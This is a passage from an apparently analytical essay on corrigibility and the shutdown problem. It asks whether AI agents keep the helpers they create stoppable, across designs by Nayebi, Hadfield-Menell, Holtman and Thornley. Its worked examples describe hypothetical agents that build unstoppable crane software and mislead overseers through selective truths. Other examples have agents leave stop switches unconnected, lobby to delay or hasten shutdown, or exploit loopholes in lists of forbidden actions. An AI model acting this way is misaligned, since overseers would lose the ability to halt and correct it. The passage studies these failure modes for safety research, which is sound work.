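*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* puts safety into the objective as a set of priorities. Nayebi's agent maximizes a weighted sum of five components:

- *Deference*: 1 if the agent proposes an action and waits for approval, −1 if it acts without approval or switches itself off.
- *Switch access*: a penalty for any change in the chance that the off switch works.
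- *Truthfulness*: 1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise.
- *Low impact*: a penalty, up to 1, for changing how well a range of other goals could do.
- *The task*: ordinary usefulness, between −B and B.

The weights make the ordering lexicographic, meaning that a lower-ranked objective matters only when all the higher-ranked ones are tied. Suppose B is 100 and any impact incurs the full penalty of 1. The weights 403, 203, 202, 201 and 1 then satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval lowers the total by 806. In return, the agent could gain at most 404 on truthfulness, 201 on low impact and 200 on the task, which adds up to 805, so it always waits for approval.

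Theorem 3 covers agents that create other agents. It extends the game to many rounds and adds a "spawn" action, which starts a new agent from source code, model weights or a prompt. The theorem puts an upper bound on the probability that the agent ever acts without approval, lies or takes a step with too much impact, even if it has learned the five components imperfectly.

In this result, Nayebi assumes that helpers are stoppable. He defines the spawn action so that every new agent inherits the parent's five components, so the parent never has to choose between a stoppable and an unstoppable helper. None of the three failures in the theorem is a helper refusing to stop. This would be reasonable for a platform where agents can only launch approved copies of themselves, but the protection would then come from the platform, and it wouldn't matter whether the parent would give anything up to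 keep its helpers stoppable.

The crane software falls outside the assumption. Nayebi's examples of ordinary actions include writing, so an agent could write the control program without using the spawn action, and a program that moves a crane couldn't hold five values. The switch-access component wouldn't help either, because it measures whether the parent's own switch works. In the workshop version of the paper, published in February 2026, the parent counts as off even while the world around it keeps changing, so it would count as off while the cranes kept moving. The low-impact component could give the parent a reason to write the stop routine, but only if designers include a measure of whether overseers can halt the machinery.

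In the workshop version, the objective does give the agent a reason to keep one kind of delegate corrigible, namely modified versions of itself. The low-impact component includes a measure of whether the agent's own five components and their weights are unchanged, so rewriting them incurs a penalty.

Theorem 3 also has technical limits, which concern γ, the factor by which it discounts later rewards each round. According to the appendix of the full version, the weights alone are enough only if γ is below one third at best, and for agents with a higher γ, designers also have to cap the rewards. Taken together, the theorem's conditions appear to require γ below one tenth, so that a reward three rounds away counts for less than a thousandth of its value. One condition requires the low-impact weight to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that includes all four safety weights, and the ordering of the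 weights forces that sum above 4.5 times the low-impact weight.

The bound on failure also loosens quickly over time. With γ at 0.9 and 100 rounds, it multiplies the agent's errors by about 340,000, so it is informative only if those errors are tiny. The workshop version makes more modest claims than the full one and states that the results are not a ready-made solution for current language models.

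### Checking a helper before launch

Nayebi defends inheritance by arguing that no method can check every possible helper. Proposition 4 in *Core Safety Values* shows that no program can determine, for every agent and every environment, whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. For any given program, the proof builds an agent that violates corrigibility if and only if that program finishes running. A perfect checker could therefore determine whether any given program finishes, which Alan Turing proved impossible.

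The same result applies to Hudson's list of forbidden actions. If helpers can be arbitrary programs, no method can correctly determine for every helper whether it will stay stoppable. The agent could still use a cautious list that forbids every helper except those from a small family that engineers have verified, such as programs built on a tested template. This list would forbid many harmless helpers, so the agent would give up more task value than it would with a perfect list.

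Nayebi also shows that checking becomes feasible over a fixed number of steps, because a checker can run the agent repeatedly and count violations. For a helper, this means sending stop orders during trial runs. The test doesn't cover later steps. In the proof's version, an agent passes if its estimated violation rate is below one in four, so a helper that ignored a stop order in one run out of ten would usually pass. Testers could set a stricter limit, but they would need more runs to find rare failures.

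### Searching for what the definition misses

In 2015, Soares and colleagues considered and rejected the use of penalties, including one for building agents without shutdown buttons. Their main example is deception. An agent that expects its programmers to change its goal has reason to mislead them. A penalty for deception doesn't remove that reason, so the agent looks for ways to influence the programmers' beliefs that fall outside the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues consider this search dangerous even if it is likely to fail, because a system that runs it already has interests opposed to those of its programmers. They compare the penalty to adding a cooling element to a toaster that burns bread, when it would be better to redesign the heating coil.

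The argument is strongest when the agent would gain a lot from what the penalty forbids. Hudson's extended refusal is meant to reduce that gain before any penalty is applied. In the construction case, an agent with only a penalty would gain 7 units by finding an unstoppable design that the definition doesn't cover. With the extended refusal it would gain 1, because it would no longer expect to lose anything from a stop order. The remaining unit is the ordinary saving from leaving out a feature.

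That is an improvement, but a maximizer will still exploit a gap in the list of forbidden actions, even to gain one unit. If the list misses helpers that restart themselves, and such a helper scores 100 against 99 for a stoppable one, the agent builds the self-restarting helper. It doesn't need to want to escape control, because it finds this helper by comparing all the available actions. The gain can also be much larger, as when the best unstoppable helper is worth 70 and the best stoppable one 40. The agent then gains 30 by finding a version of the unstoppable helper that isn't on the list. Myopia doesn't remove this incentive, because Q already includes the helper's long-run value.

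Nayebi's weights alone are not enough to meet the objection. If an unstoppable crane program has no effect on the four safety components, multiplying those components by a million doesn't change the agent's choice, which then depends only on the task. Nayebi accepts this in general terms, writing that the design shifts the risk to the quality of the data and evaluations behind each component.

Requiring the agent to wait for approval is a better answer, because a person then has to approve any plan that exploits a loophole in the definition. But the agent chooses what to tell that person. In Nayebi's proof, once the safety components are satisfied, the agent sends the true message with the highest expected task value. Suppose software with no stop routine is worth 100 units if approved, stoppable software is worth 99, and a rejected proposal is worth nothing. An overseer approves a proposal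 95% of the time if it describes only the construction schedule, and 60% of the time if it mentions that the software has no stop routine. Proposing the unstoppable software then has an expected value of 95 units if the agent doesn't mention the missing routine and 60 if it does. Proposing the stoppable version, with the same 95% chance of approval, comes to about 94. The agent therefore proposes the unstoppable version and describes only the schedule. Nayebi relies on the low-impact component to block true but misleading statements, and whether it does so here again depends on what the designers chose to measure.

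The overseer can change the outcome by rejecting every proposal that doesn't state whether the software has a stop routine. The agent then has to choose between 60 without the routine and 94 with it, so it writes the routine. It would do so even if the stoppable version were worth only 64. This preference comes from the overseer's standards, and it lasts only as long as the overseer keeps asking about the routine and cares about the answer.

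### Written rules for deployed models

Developers of language models also state requirements in ordinary prose. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec requires a model that delegates to ensure that its subagents respect requests to stop.

That rule requires the model to ensure that its helpers are stoppable, which is stricter than forbidding unstoppable ones when the model doesn't know how a helper will respond to a stop order. If the rule only banned helpers that the model knew to be unstoppable, the model could launch an untested one. Because it has to ensure obedience, it needs some grounds for expecting it, such as a test or a channel that passes stop orders on. The rule also extends down the chain of delegation, as Hudson's recursive definition does.

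The rule does not specify how much task performance an agent should give up to keep its helpers stoppable. Read literally, "ensure" allows no exceptions, like a penalty larger than the value of the whole task. A trained model may instead treat the requirement as one consideration among several, and how much performance it gives up then depends on how strongly training has reinforced the rule. Measuring this would take tests in which the stoppable helper is slower or less capable by a known amount.

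The rule also depends on what counts as a subagent. A language model that works for another language model is one, but a scheduled script, a service that restarts itself or the software for a crane may not be. The 2015 objection is based on an agent that looks for loopholes in the wording of its instructions. A model that has learned the rule's purpose could apply it to the crane software anyway. It would then have a reason to write the stop routine, even though no list of forbidden actions had given it one.

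## Designs in which the preference follows from what the agent wants

Several designs aim to give an agent a goal that a stoppable helper serves better than an unstoppable one, so that the agent has a reason to write the stop routine without a separate rule or penalty for helpers. The goal also determines how much task value the agent will give up to make a helper stoppable.

### What a switch is worth to an uncertain agent

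*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants whatever is best for a human but isn't sure how good its planned action is. The robot can act at once without asking the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or presses its off switch.

Let U be the value of the action to the human. A rational human who knows U allows the action when U is positive and presses the switch when it is negative, so waiting is worth U or 0, whichever is higher. The robot gains

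Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

by waiting instead of taking the better of its other two options. Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks that U could have either sign. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to the theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off. The robot leaves its switch alone because a press would tell it that the action was a mistake.

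The game concerns the robot's own switch, but the same calculation works if the action is to launch a helper. Suppose a helper does 10 units of good with probability 0.8 and 20 units of harm with probability 0.2, and the human stops it exactly when it would do harm. An unstoppable helper is worth 8 − 4 = 4 units on average. A stoppable one is worth 8, so the agent would give up to 4 units for the switch.

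| Chance that the helper does good | Best result without a switch | Result with a switch | Willingness to pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 (launch nothing) | 5 | 5 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1 |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

If a stop routine takes away one unit, as in the construction case, this agent writes it only when it estimates the chance of harm at above 5%. Below 5%, it leaves the routine out, as the indifferent agent does.

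The agent may be overconfident. If it is 99% sure that a helper will do no harm, but the helper actually does harm one time in five, the agent will give up only 0.2 units for a switch worth 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent too confident in its own estimates will be hard to correct. Carey gives an example in which the reward function has a sign error and the agent is sure of the wrong goal.

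An agent that is certain about its overseers' goals can still prefer helpers that can be shut down if it is uncertain about facts. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a robot that knows exactly what a human wants may still lack some fact that the human has. On a building site, for example, a foreman may see a worker under a crane's load when the crane's sensors have missed the worker. If the chance of this is one in a thousand and the accident would be as bad as losing 5,000 units, the stop routine is worth about 5 units to an agent that cares about the worker. For heavy machinery, uncertainty about facts is probably a more dependable reason to write the routine than uncertainty about what the overseers value.

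A switch is worth less if the stop order comes late. If a harmful helper does half its damage before anyone stops it, the switch's value in the example falls from 4 units to 2.

The overseers' access to the switch is also worth less if the parent can monitor the helper on its own. In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable its switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Suppose the parent keeps a private stop command and catches nine in ten harmful helpers. The overseers can then prevent only the remaining 0.2 × 0.1 × 20 = 0.4 units of harm. If connecting the command to their console uses up one unit, the parent leaves it unconnected, and only the parent can stop the helper.

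### When overseers make mistakes

So far the human has stopped every harmful helper and no others. Suppose instead that the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the helper is good or bad. In the 80% case, a stoppable helper is worth 8 − 12e, so the switch is worth 4 − 12e. An error rate of one in ten lowers the switch's value to 2.8 units, and an error rate of one in three lowers it to zero.

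A confident agent tolerates far less error from the overseers. At 99% confidence, the switch is worth 0.2 − 10.1e, which is negative once the overseers make mistakes more than about 2% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, the agent would give up as much as 0.3 units to prevent them from shutting the helper down. It would believe it was acting in their interest, because it expects them to stop good helpers far more often than bad ones.

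Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot that is certain of the human's preferences has reason to leave its off switch to the human only if the human is perfectly rational. Their example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give its passenger an off switch. That is reasonable for a toddler, but an agent that overrates its own judgement will treat competent overseers in much the same way.

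Their fuller model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. If the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², then

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, π′ is how fast that probability rises with U, and C is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is what the human's judgement adds, and the second is what the robot would expect to lose if overrulings came at random. An overseer who stops helpers for reasons unrelated to how well they are doing contributes only to the second term, which gives the agent a reason to build helpers that the overseer can't stop.

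*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the bell curve and the particular model of human error as unrealistic. It finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics, whatever its beliefs and however the human errs. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the human first sends a signal about their preferences, and the robot interprets it with a learned model. The robot never disables its switch if the human is fully rational. If the human isn't, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty is not always enough, though. In the 80% case, if the overseers are wrong four times in ten, the switch is worth −0.8 units to an agent that is still quite unsure of its helper.

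Designers could try to preserve the preference by keeping the agent less certain than its evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this by having the robot treat a customer's expressed preference as noisier than it was. The robot's incentive to wait grew, but beyond a certain point the customer got less value from it. The robot did best when its uncertainty matched the evidence. The loss was steeper when the robot had more actions to choose from, as an agent that can write many different helpers would. The extra doubt affects all the agent's decisions, so it is less useful even on tasks that involve no helper.

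### What Holtman's agents protect

Koen Holtman's designs don't rely on uncertainty. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020), a revision of a 2019 paper, keeps a correction term much like the one from 2015 but changes the model of the agent. Holtman treats the reward function as part of the world, so the agent's actions can rewrite it, whereas Soares and colleagues placed the utility function outside the world, where nothing could alter it. Holtman's agent judges every possible future by its current function, so it avoids changes that would lead a later version of itself to make choices that score worse by that function.

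This alone doesn't show that the agent will protect the part of the function that rewards shutdown, since the correction term might compensate it for the loss. Holtman argues that the term doesn't compensate it. His correction subtracts a benchmark, which is the value that an agent with an intact shutdown function and no other goal could achieve from the moment the button is pressed, whatever function the real agent has by then.

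Applying the formula to the construction case shows which losses the agent has to bear:

| What the agent did before the press | Actual shutdown score | Benchmark subtracted | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept its shutdown function, built stoppable cranes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Built stoppable cranes, but rewrote its shutdown function to ignore the order | −50 | 0 | −50 |
| Kept its shutdown function, built unstoppable cranes | −50 | −50 | 0 |

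In the second row, an intact agent could have halted the cranes, so the benchmark stays at 0 and the agent bears the whole loss. If it expects a one-in-ten chance that the button will be pressed, it will give up to 5 units to keep its shutdown function. In the third row, even an agent that wanted only a proper shutdown couldn't halt the cranes, so the benchmark falls by as much as the score and the agent is as fully compensated as the 2015 agent.

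Holtman proves the result in the second row for any world in which a press has some chance of happening, provided that the rewritten agent would still meet his conditions for corrigibility. He also simulates an agent that runs a car factory. Before the press, it gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. After the press, the reward for a petrol car falls to −2. The agent refuses to rewrite its function if the change would lead it to make different cars after the press. It is indifferent to a change that would raise the reward for petrol cars only to 0.5, because electric cars would still have the higher reward.

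To measure how strong this preference is, Holtman offers the agent free petrol cars in return for deleting its correction term. It turns down four cars and accepts six. Once it accepts, its successor lobbies to delay the button press. Holtman then adds a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the reward function, and the agent turns down 5,004 cars and accepts 5,006. The extra 5,000 cars exactly offset the penalty. Holtman warns that with a large penalty, the agent may devote a lot of resources to protecting its function from meteorites, and anyone who threatens to tamper with the function can extort a couple of cars, even if the threat isn't very credible.

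The emergent incentive and the penalty both concern the function that the agent itself runs on. They cover a modified version of the agent or a successor that replaces it, but not a crane program or a second agent working alongside the first.

Holtman also tests helpers of that kind. The agent can build a second petrol car line, run by a sub-agent that either obeys a stop signal or has no way to process one. Both sub-agents cost the same, and the agent with the correction term is indifferent between them, as the third row of the table predicts. It would therefore build the one that can't be stopped if that one were even slightly cheaper. Holtman gets the agent to choose the stoppable version by adding a further penalty of 10,000, which applies in any world state where a shutdown agent would score below a set minimum. Even then, the agent sends the stop signal only after the button press,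 and the signal takes a step to arrive, so the second line makes ten more unwanted cars.

With this further penalty, what the agent would give up to avoid an outcome jumps sharply once the outcome scores below the minimum. If the minimum in the construction case were −10, the agent would give up almost anything to avoid cranes that score −50, but nothing to avoid cranes that score −9.

Holtman also tries giving the agent only 90% of the correction, so that what happens after a press has some effect on its earlier decisions. This agent also builds the stoppable line, but it has a weak incentive to lobby. In the construction case, with a one-in-ten chance of a press, it would give up about half a unit to make the cranes stoppable and about one unit to prevent its own shutdown. It would therefore leave out a stop routine that took away one unit.

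### The disagreement with Thornley

In a footnote, Thornley writes that Holtman's agents behave as if they were certain not to be shut down, so they have no incentive to preserve their ability to respond to shutdown commands. He attributes the proposal to a 2020 paper, but Holtman has two papers from that year, and the criticism fits one better than the other.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (Holtman, 2020) describes an agent whose goals people can replace through an input terminal. Until they do, the agent takes exactly the actions it would take if its goals were never going to change. Holtman calls this bureaucratic blindness, after civil servants who go on applying a policy until the day it ends. In one simulation, the agent stops production to build extra machinery for petrol cars just before people switch it to electric cars, and never uses the machinery.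 In another, it skips maintenance on its electric car equipment. The equipment breaks, so the agent accepts the new instruction but cannot carry it out, and it can do nothing useful for the rest of the run.

Thornley's description is too strong for the earlier paper. An agent that treated a press as impossible would have no reason to protect its shutdown function, and Holtman proves that his agent does protect it. Holtman also warns that it is not completely accurate to say the agent believes nobody will ever press the button. He does prove that before a press the agent acts as if it cared only about normal work, but the proof assumes that the agent never does anything to change its reward function. Holtman is therefore right about the agent's own function, while Thornley is right about helpers and equipment unless designers add the threshold penalty.

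A later design, from *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021), fits Thornley's description more closely. Its agent plans in an imagined world where later signals from its input terminal do not affect how its actions are rewarded. The agent therefore has no direct incentive to spend resources on controlling the terminal. For the same reason, it gains nothing by keeping a helper connected to the terminal.

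Holtman's earlier paper nevertheless claims to meet all five of the 2015 conditions, including the fourth, about subagents. For helpers that do the main task, the claim rests on the threshold penalty. Holtman's example of a helper that does only part of the task is a subagent that makes petrol engines. The shutdown function counts only finished cars, so none of the simulated agents would have a reason to make the engine line stoppable. For such helpers, the claim rests on Holtman's expectation that a capable agent will build a stop function anyway, because it can't be sure which parts of the task it will want done later.

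This is a sensible argument for keeping options open. If there is a one-in-five chance that the agent's plans will change, and an unstoppable engine line would then waste 15 units, a stop command is worth 3 units to the agent. However, the agent is considering changes to its own plans under its present goal. Because of its bureaucratic blindness, it gives no weight to the possibility that its overseers will want something else. It also has no reason to give the overseers the stop command, or to use it for them after they press the shutdown button, because its shutdown function ignores engines.

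Holtman suggests other remedies. Society could make sure that components with built-in stop functions are always the cheapest to buy. This would work even on an agent that won't give up anything for a stoppable helper. Designers could also make the shutdown function measure more, but they would then have to define a sub-agent and what it means to stop one. In Holtman's example of this difficulty, the agent founds and subsidizes a hobby club whose members build engines for its cars because they enjoy it. If someone presses the button, the agent can stop the subsidies, but it is unclear whether it should also disband the club.

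The later paper is more cautious. It lists sub-agents without a stop button among the remaining concerns and calls the problem of proving anything about sub-agents "still largely open". It adds that building an unstoppable sub-agent can be a winning move in some competitive situations.

While working on his proof, Holtman noticed that the benchmark can give the agent a reason to build a device that reads its reward function and disrupts electric car production if it finds a pure shutdown function there. The real agent never sets the device off because it has a combined function, but the imaginary agent in the benchmark does, which lowers the benchmark. In the construction case, a device that reduced the benchmark from 0 to −50 would make every press worth an extra 50 units. The simulated agent builds the device and then lobbies for an earlier press. Holtman's revised correction term solves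 this problem.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

A more radical proposal gives the agent no task of its own. Its only goal is that the people it answers to can see what it is doing, correct it and stop it. If they ask for a building, it puts one up because following their instructions is part of leaving them in charge.

Such an agent has a direct reason to build helpers that people can stop, since a helper they couldn't stop would reduce the human control the agent aims to preserve. This holds whether or not the helper counts as a subagent. A stop command that only the parent agent could use wouldn't satisfy the goal, because people must be able to halt the helper themselves.

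From this point of view, making an agent indifferent to the shutdown button will not lead to corrigibility. U_N and U_S score states of the world, such as finished buildings and halted cranes, while corrigibility is a relationship between an agent and the people it serves. An agent that is merely indifferent to a press has no interest in that relationship, so designers have to add separate clauses about helpers, damaged switches and deception. If the agent instead wants people to be able to correct it, that desire gives it a reason to build helpers that can be shut down, repair a damaged switch and avoid deceiving people.

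How much task value this agent would give up to keep its helper stoppable is harder to calculate, because task value matters to it only through what people have asked for. If the stop routine takes one unit out of a hundred, the agent can assume that the overseers would accept the loss. If the only stoppable design takes forty units, it should tell them and let them choose. Above some level of loss, the agent asks the overseers and lets their answer set the limit, rather than trading work for control at a fixed rate. This also avoids the wasteful rechecking that worried Soares and colleagues, provided that the overseers would rather have the building than the extra checks.

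The overseers might tell the agent to leave the shutdown routine out of the cranes. Obeying keeps them in charge now but leaves them unable to stop the cranes later. If the agent refuses, it protects their future control by overriding their present decision. An agent that maximizes human control might go further and prevent people from giving up any authority, even though it is meant to serve them. An agent that defers to every order would build helpers that can't be shut down for any overseer who wanted to save time. A reasonable compromise is for the agent to explain what the overseers would lose, ask them to confirm, and then comply. But the agent would need to have learned how to balance obeying people now with preserving their control later, and the goal "keep people in control" doesn't specify that by itself.

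A more passive version of the goal gives the agent no inclination to create other agents. Nobody would have to worry about how its helpers behaved, but it would lose every benefit of delegation. That may suit an assistant that answers questions, but not an agent running a construction project, which needs to create software to operate the cranes.

### Agents that want to be shut down

Designers could also make shutdown the agent's goal. The agent would then have no reason to resist the button, but it would violate the third condition from 2015, that the agent should have no reason to press the button itself. Thornley thinks agents that seek shutdown are unlikely to be very useful, but refers readers to Goldstein and Robinson (2025) on the question. In principle, overseers could get useful work out of such an agent if they controlled the switch and promised to press it when the job was done.

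An agent that wants its own shutdown has no evident reason to make its helpers stoppable. Suppose it loses one unit of utility for each hour before shutdown, and a routine for stopping the helpers takes an hour to write. The routine would matter only to people still around after the agent has shut down, so the agent leaves it out rather than accept any loss of utility.

The overseers can change this by refusing to press the switch until they have checked that every helper stops on command. If they inspect half of all projects, and a failed inspection means ten more hours of work, leaving out the shutdown routine adds an average of five hours, so the agent would spend up to five hours writing one. Overseers have more influence over this agent than over Thornley's neutral agents, which don't care whether they are shut down sooner or later. But the agent will value the routine only to the extent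 that inspections give it a reason to.

Overseers could make matters worse by responding badly to runaway helpers. If the building takes a hundred hours, but runaway cranes would frighten the overseers into switching everything off within two, an agent that wants to be shut down can be shut down 98 hours sooner by building cranes that run away. It would accept a worse result on its task to make them unstoppable. If the overseers guard the switch too closely, the agent may build a helper to reach it. That helper is most useful if nobody can stop it on the way, and the agent doesn't care what the helper does after the switch is pressed.

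## Where the positions part: price, repeated delegation and ease of training

The published designs differ in how much an agent would give up to keep a helper stoppable, from nothing to the whole task, and their supporters disagree about how much it should give up. They also disagree about whether the disposition to keep helpers stoppable persists when helpers build their own helpers, whether training can produce it, and whether a solution to the shutdown problem has to deal with helpers at all.

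### How high the price should go

Soares and colleagues reject an unlimited price in a footnote, where they worry about an agent that keeps "verifying and reverifying" that it can stop. The effort spent on checking is separate from what the agent gives up by choosing a stoppable helper over an unstoppable one. In the construction case, the agent gives up one unit to write the stop routine, then has to decide how often to test it.

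Suppose one new routine in ten has a hidden fault. Each test uses 0.1 units and has a 90% chance of finding a remaining fault, which the agent then repairs. If the agent loses K units whenever it launches machinery that won't stop, the first test is worth 0.09K to it, and each further test is worth a tenth as much as the one before.

| Loss for launching machinery that won't stop (K) | Does the agent write the routine? | How often does it test the routine? |
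|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | No | Never |
| 5 | Yes | Once |
| 101 | Yes | Twice |
| 200,000 | Yes | Six times |
| Unlimited | Yes | Without end |

A K of 0.01 is like the small bonus in *Corrigibility Transformation*, which only has to break an exact tie. Here the stop routine takes away a whole unit, so a bonus of 0.01 changes nothing. A K of 5 matches the expected harm from the unstoppable cranes if the chance of a stop order is one in ten, and it produces sensible behaviour.

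Even the penalty of 200,000 leads to only six tests, which together use up 0.6 units. The agent in the footnote needs a preference with no limit, under which any reduction in the risk justifies any amount of work. By its thousandth test, that agent would have used up the building's entire value.

A very large penalty can stop an agent from building anything when testing can't remove the risk. If one routine in a thousand has a fault that no test will find, an agent with a K of 200,000 expects to lose 200 units by building. The project is worth only 100, so the agent builds nothing. With a K of 5, the expected loss is 0.005 units, so the agent goes ahead. An agent that gives stoppability absolute priority would also build nothing, but it would still face the risk that its own shutdown code contains such a fault.

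The best argument for a large penalty is that the agent measures its losses in U_N, which Soares and colleagues call potentially flawed and therefore untrusted. Designers may set the penalty, K, at 5 because they expect the stop routine to reduce U_N by about one unit. If a mistake in U_N makes the agent value some shortcut at 1,000 units, that penalty won't stop it from leaving the routine out. Designers can cap the task reward, as Nayebi does in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, and set the penalty above the cap. That protects against the mistake but brings back the problem of an agent that builds nothing.

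A better arrangement might set separate limits on risk and testing. The agent could refuse to launch any helper that it thinks has more than a 1% chance of ignoring a stop order, however useful the helper is. It could also have a fixed limit on testing, and ask its overseers what to do if it reaches that limit before its risk estimate is low enough. Someone would have to choose both limits, and the first would depend on the accuracy of the agent's estimates. But the benefits of a shortcut could never justify exceeding the risk limit, and the agent wouldn't keep testing indefinitely.

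Thorstad argues that indifference has a drawback too, because POST imposes a high "safety tax", meaning performance lost for the sake of safety. In his example, a run on a small grid lasts two timesteps unless the agent presses a button that adds three more. An agent that maximizes coins presses the button and collects both coins on the grid. A neutral agent chooses at random between the short run and the long one, and would do so even if the long run offered a thousand coins. Thorstad compares its reasoning to the bad argument that people shouldn't pay taxes because they are better off keeping the money whether or not they end up in jail.

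Overseers can recover some of the loss by granting the longer run themselves. Hudson similarly objects that Thornley's agents treat a very small chance of surviving a shutdown command as a certainty. With equal scales, a neutral agent would give up one unit if shutdown comes early, which is almost certain, to gain three units if it comes late, which has a one-in-a-million chance. A design can therefore lose a lot of value even if its agents would give up nothing to make their helpers stoppable.

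### When helpers build helpers

A small risk at each step adds up when delegation is repeated. If each generation has a 0.99 probability of staying stoppable, independently of the others, the probability that 100 generations all stay stoppable is 0.99^100, or about 0.37.

| Chance that each generation stays stoppable | All of 10 generations | All of 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% |
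| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

Long chains of delegation may be rare, but an agent can create a similar number of helpers by delegating widely. If it launches ten helpers and each of them launches ten more, there are 110 helpers after two generations. If each helper has a 99% chance of being stoppable, the chance that all of them are stoppable is 33%.

These figures are wrong for exact copies, which share the original's faults. If the original is stoppable with probability 0.99, so is the entire line. The expected number of unstoppable agents in a line of a hundred is still one, as it is when agents fail independently, but copying concentrates the failures. On average, 99 lines out of a hundred have no unstoppable agents, and in the other line every agent is unstoppable. Copies are at least easier to check, because testing one gives information about all of them, though not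 about the connection that carries the stop order to each machine.

Independence also fails for an indifferent agent that writes new helpers from scratch. It makes them stoppable when doing so takes fewer resources, and successive generations tend to use the same tools. As long as the standard framework includes a stop command, nearly every generation will have one. If someone releases a faster framework without the command, nearly every later generation will lack it. The 99% would then depend more on the available software than on the agent, and it could change suddenly.

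If each generation passes on a preference for helpers that can be shut down, a parent has some reason to correct mistakes. Suppose one helper in a hundred would be unstoppable, and the parent finds and repairs nine in ten of these. The share of helpers that can be stopped rises from 99% to 99.9%, and the chance that all of a hundred successive generations can be stopped rises from 37% to 90%. But the parent has to care about later generations as well as its direct helpers. Otherwise it might write a site manager program that stops on command, and the site manager might write crane software that doesn't. Once a helper has lost the preference, it also has no reason to restore it in the helpers it builds. Neutrality has this weakness from the start, because a neutral parent has no reason to check that its helpers are neutral.

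Nayebi's theorem about agents that create other agents avoids this problem by setting the chance of successful inheritance at 100%.

The chance of failure might instead rise with each generation, because agents will often build successors more capable than themselves. *Utility Engineering* (2025) measured how much language models valued futures in which their own preferences had reversed, and found that larger models were less inclined to accept severe reversals. The researchers caution that this doesn't show models actively resisting changes. The models date from early 2025 or before, and none had to build a helper. But if the risk grew by one percentage point per generation, from 1% to 10%, the chance that ten generations all stayed stoppable would be 57%, compared with 90% if the risk stayed at 1%.

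### What training can instil

Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence. The other two are training agents to always do what people want and training them to be reliably averse to resisting shutdown. He gives four reasons why both might fail. Developers may reward the wrong behaviour, or the agent may learn the wrong lesson from the right rewards. Nobody can yet check which lesson it has learned, and it may start to work against its developers partway through training. Thornley thinks all four problems arise partly because both dispositions are complex, so he looks for a condition as simple as POST.

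The requirement to build only helpers that can be stopped is also complex, and even "stop" is hard to define. Soares and colleagues ask what an agent should do if it receives a shutdown signal after it has started constructing a building. Letting go of the heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, but taking down everything it has started could keep parts of the agent running for days.

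However, part of the requirement is easy to state. The rule "Every process you start must end within ten seconds of a signed stop order" requires no judgement about what people prefer, and a training program can score compliance automatically by sending the order. For cranes, an engineer, not the agent, would have to define a safe halt. Training might instil this rule about as easily as neutrality. It may be much harder to train an agent not to build helpers that talk overseers out of giving the order, because the agent has to tell manipulation from honest advice, which is the kind of distinction Thornley has in mind.

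Simplicity may also be a poor guide to what training will produce. According to a comment in the forum discussion *I’m sure Eliezer has written about this previously*, Yudkowsky thinks that corrigibility probably has a core that is simpler than human values as a whole. But he expects it to be very hard to find by training on human-labelled examples, because deference is unnatural for a mind. If a simple disposition can be that hard to instil, the simplicity of POST is weak evidence that training will work. The experiments by Cullen and colleagues are better evidence, though they cover only small agents.

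The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* gives a reason to think that complex dispositions can be easy to instil. Language models learn from vast amounts of human writing before anyone trains them to behave well, so they must understand concepts such as helpfulness and honesty very early, which makes those concepts more likely to shape their motivations. A model that already understands what it means to leave a supervisor in charge doesn't need to learn the idea from rewards. However, the essay acknowledges that a model could fully understand the idea without caring about it.

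Thorstad adds a reason to expect such a preference to extend beyond the training examples. He argues that models learn general features of situations, so one that has learned not to steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino snake. By the same reasoning, a model trained to put stop commands in its scripts might also put them in crane software. The comparison is encouraging but imperfect, because stealing one snake obviously resembles stealing another, while the model may not classify crane software as a helper at all.

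A weak and patchy preference for stoppable helpers, added to neutrality, would make more helpers stoppable, but not all. Suppose half of an agent's helpers take fewer resources to build with a stop routine than without one, three in ten take up to half a unit more, and the other two in ten take more than that. Neutrality alone makes 50% of them stoppable. A preference strong enough to outweigh half a unit raises the share to 80%, or to about 73% if the preference is missing in a quarter of cases. At 73%, the chance that ten helpers in a row are all stoppable is about 4%.

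Stop routines that need fewer resources, which Holtman also recommends, would improve these figures. If good standard components kept the extra resources below half a unit for 99% of helpers, the weak preference would be enough for those helpers wherever it was present. An agent with neutrality, a weak preference and such components might then do almost as well as one with a strong preference, as long as the exceptions weren't the most dangerous helpers. Heavy machinery is likely to be among the exceptions, because a safe halt is harder to design for a crane than for a script.

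### Whether a solution has to cover helpers

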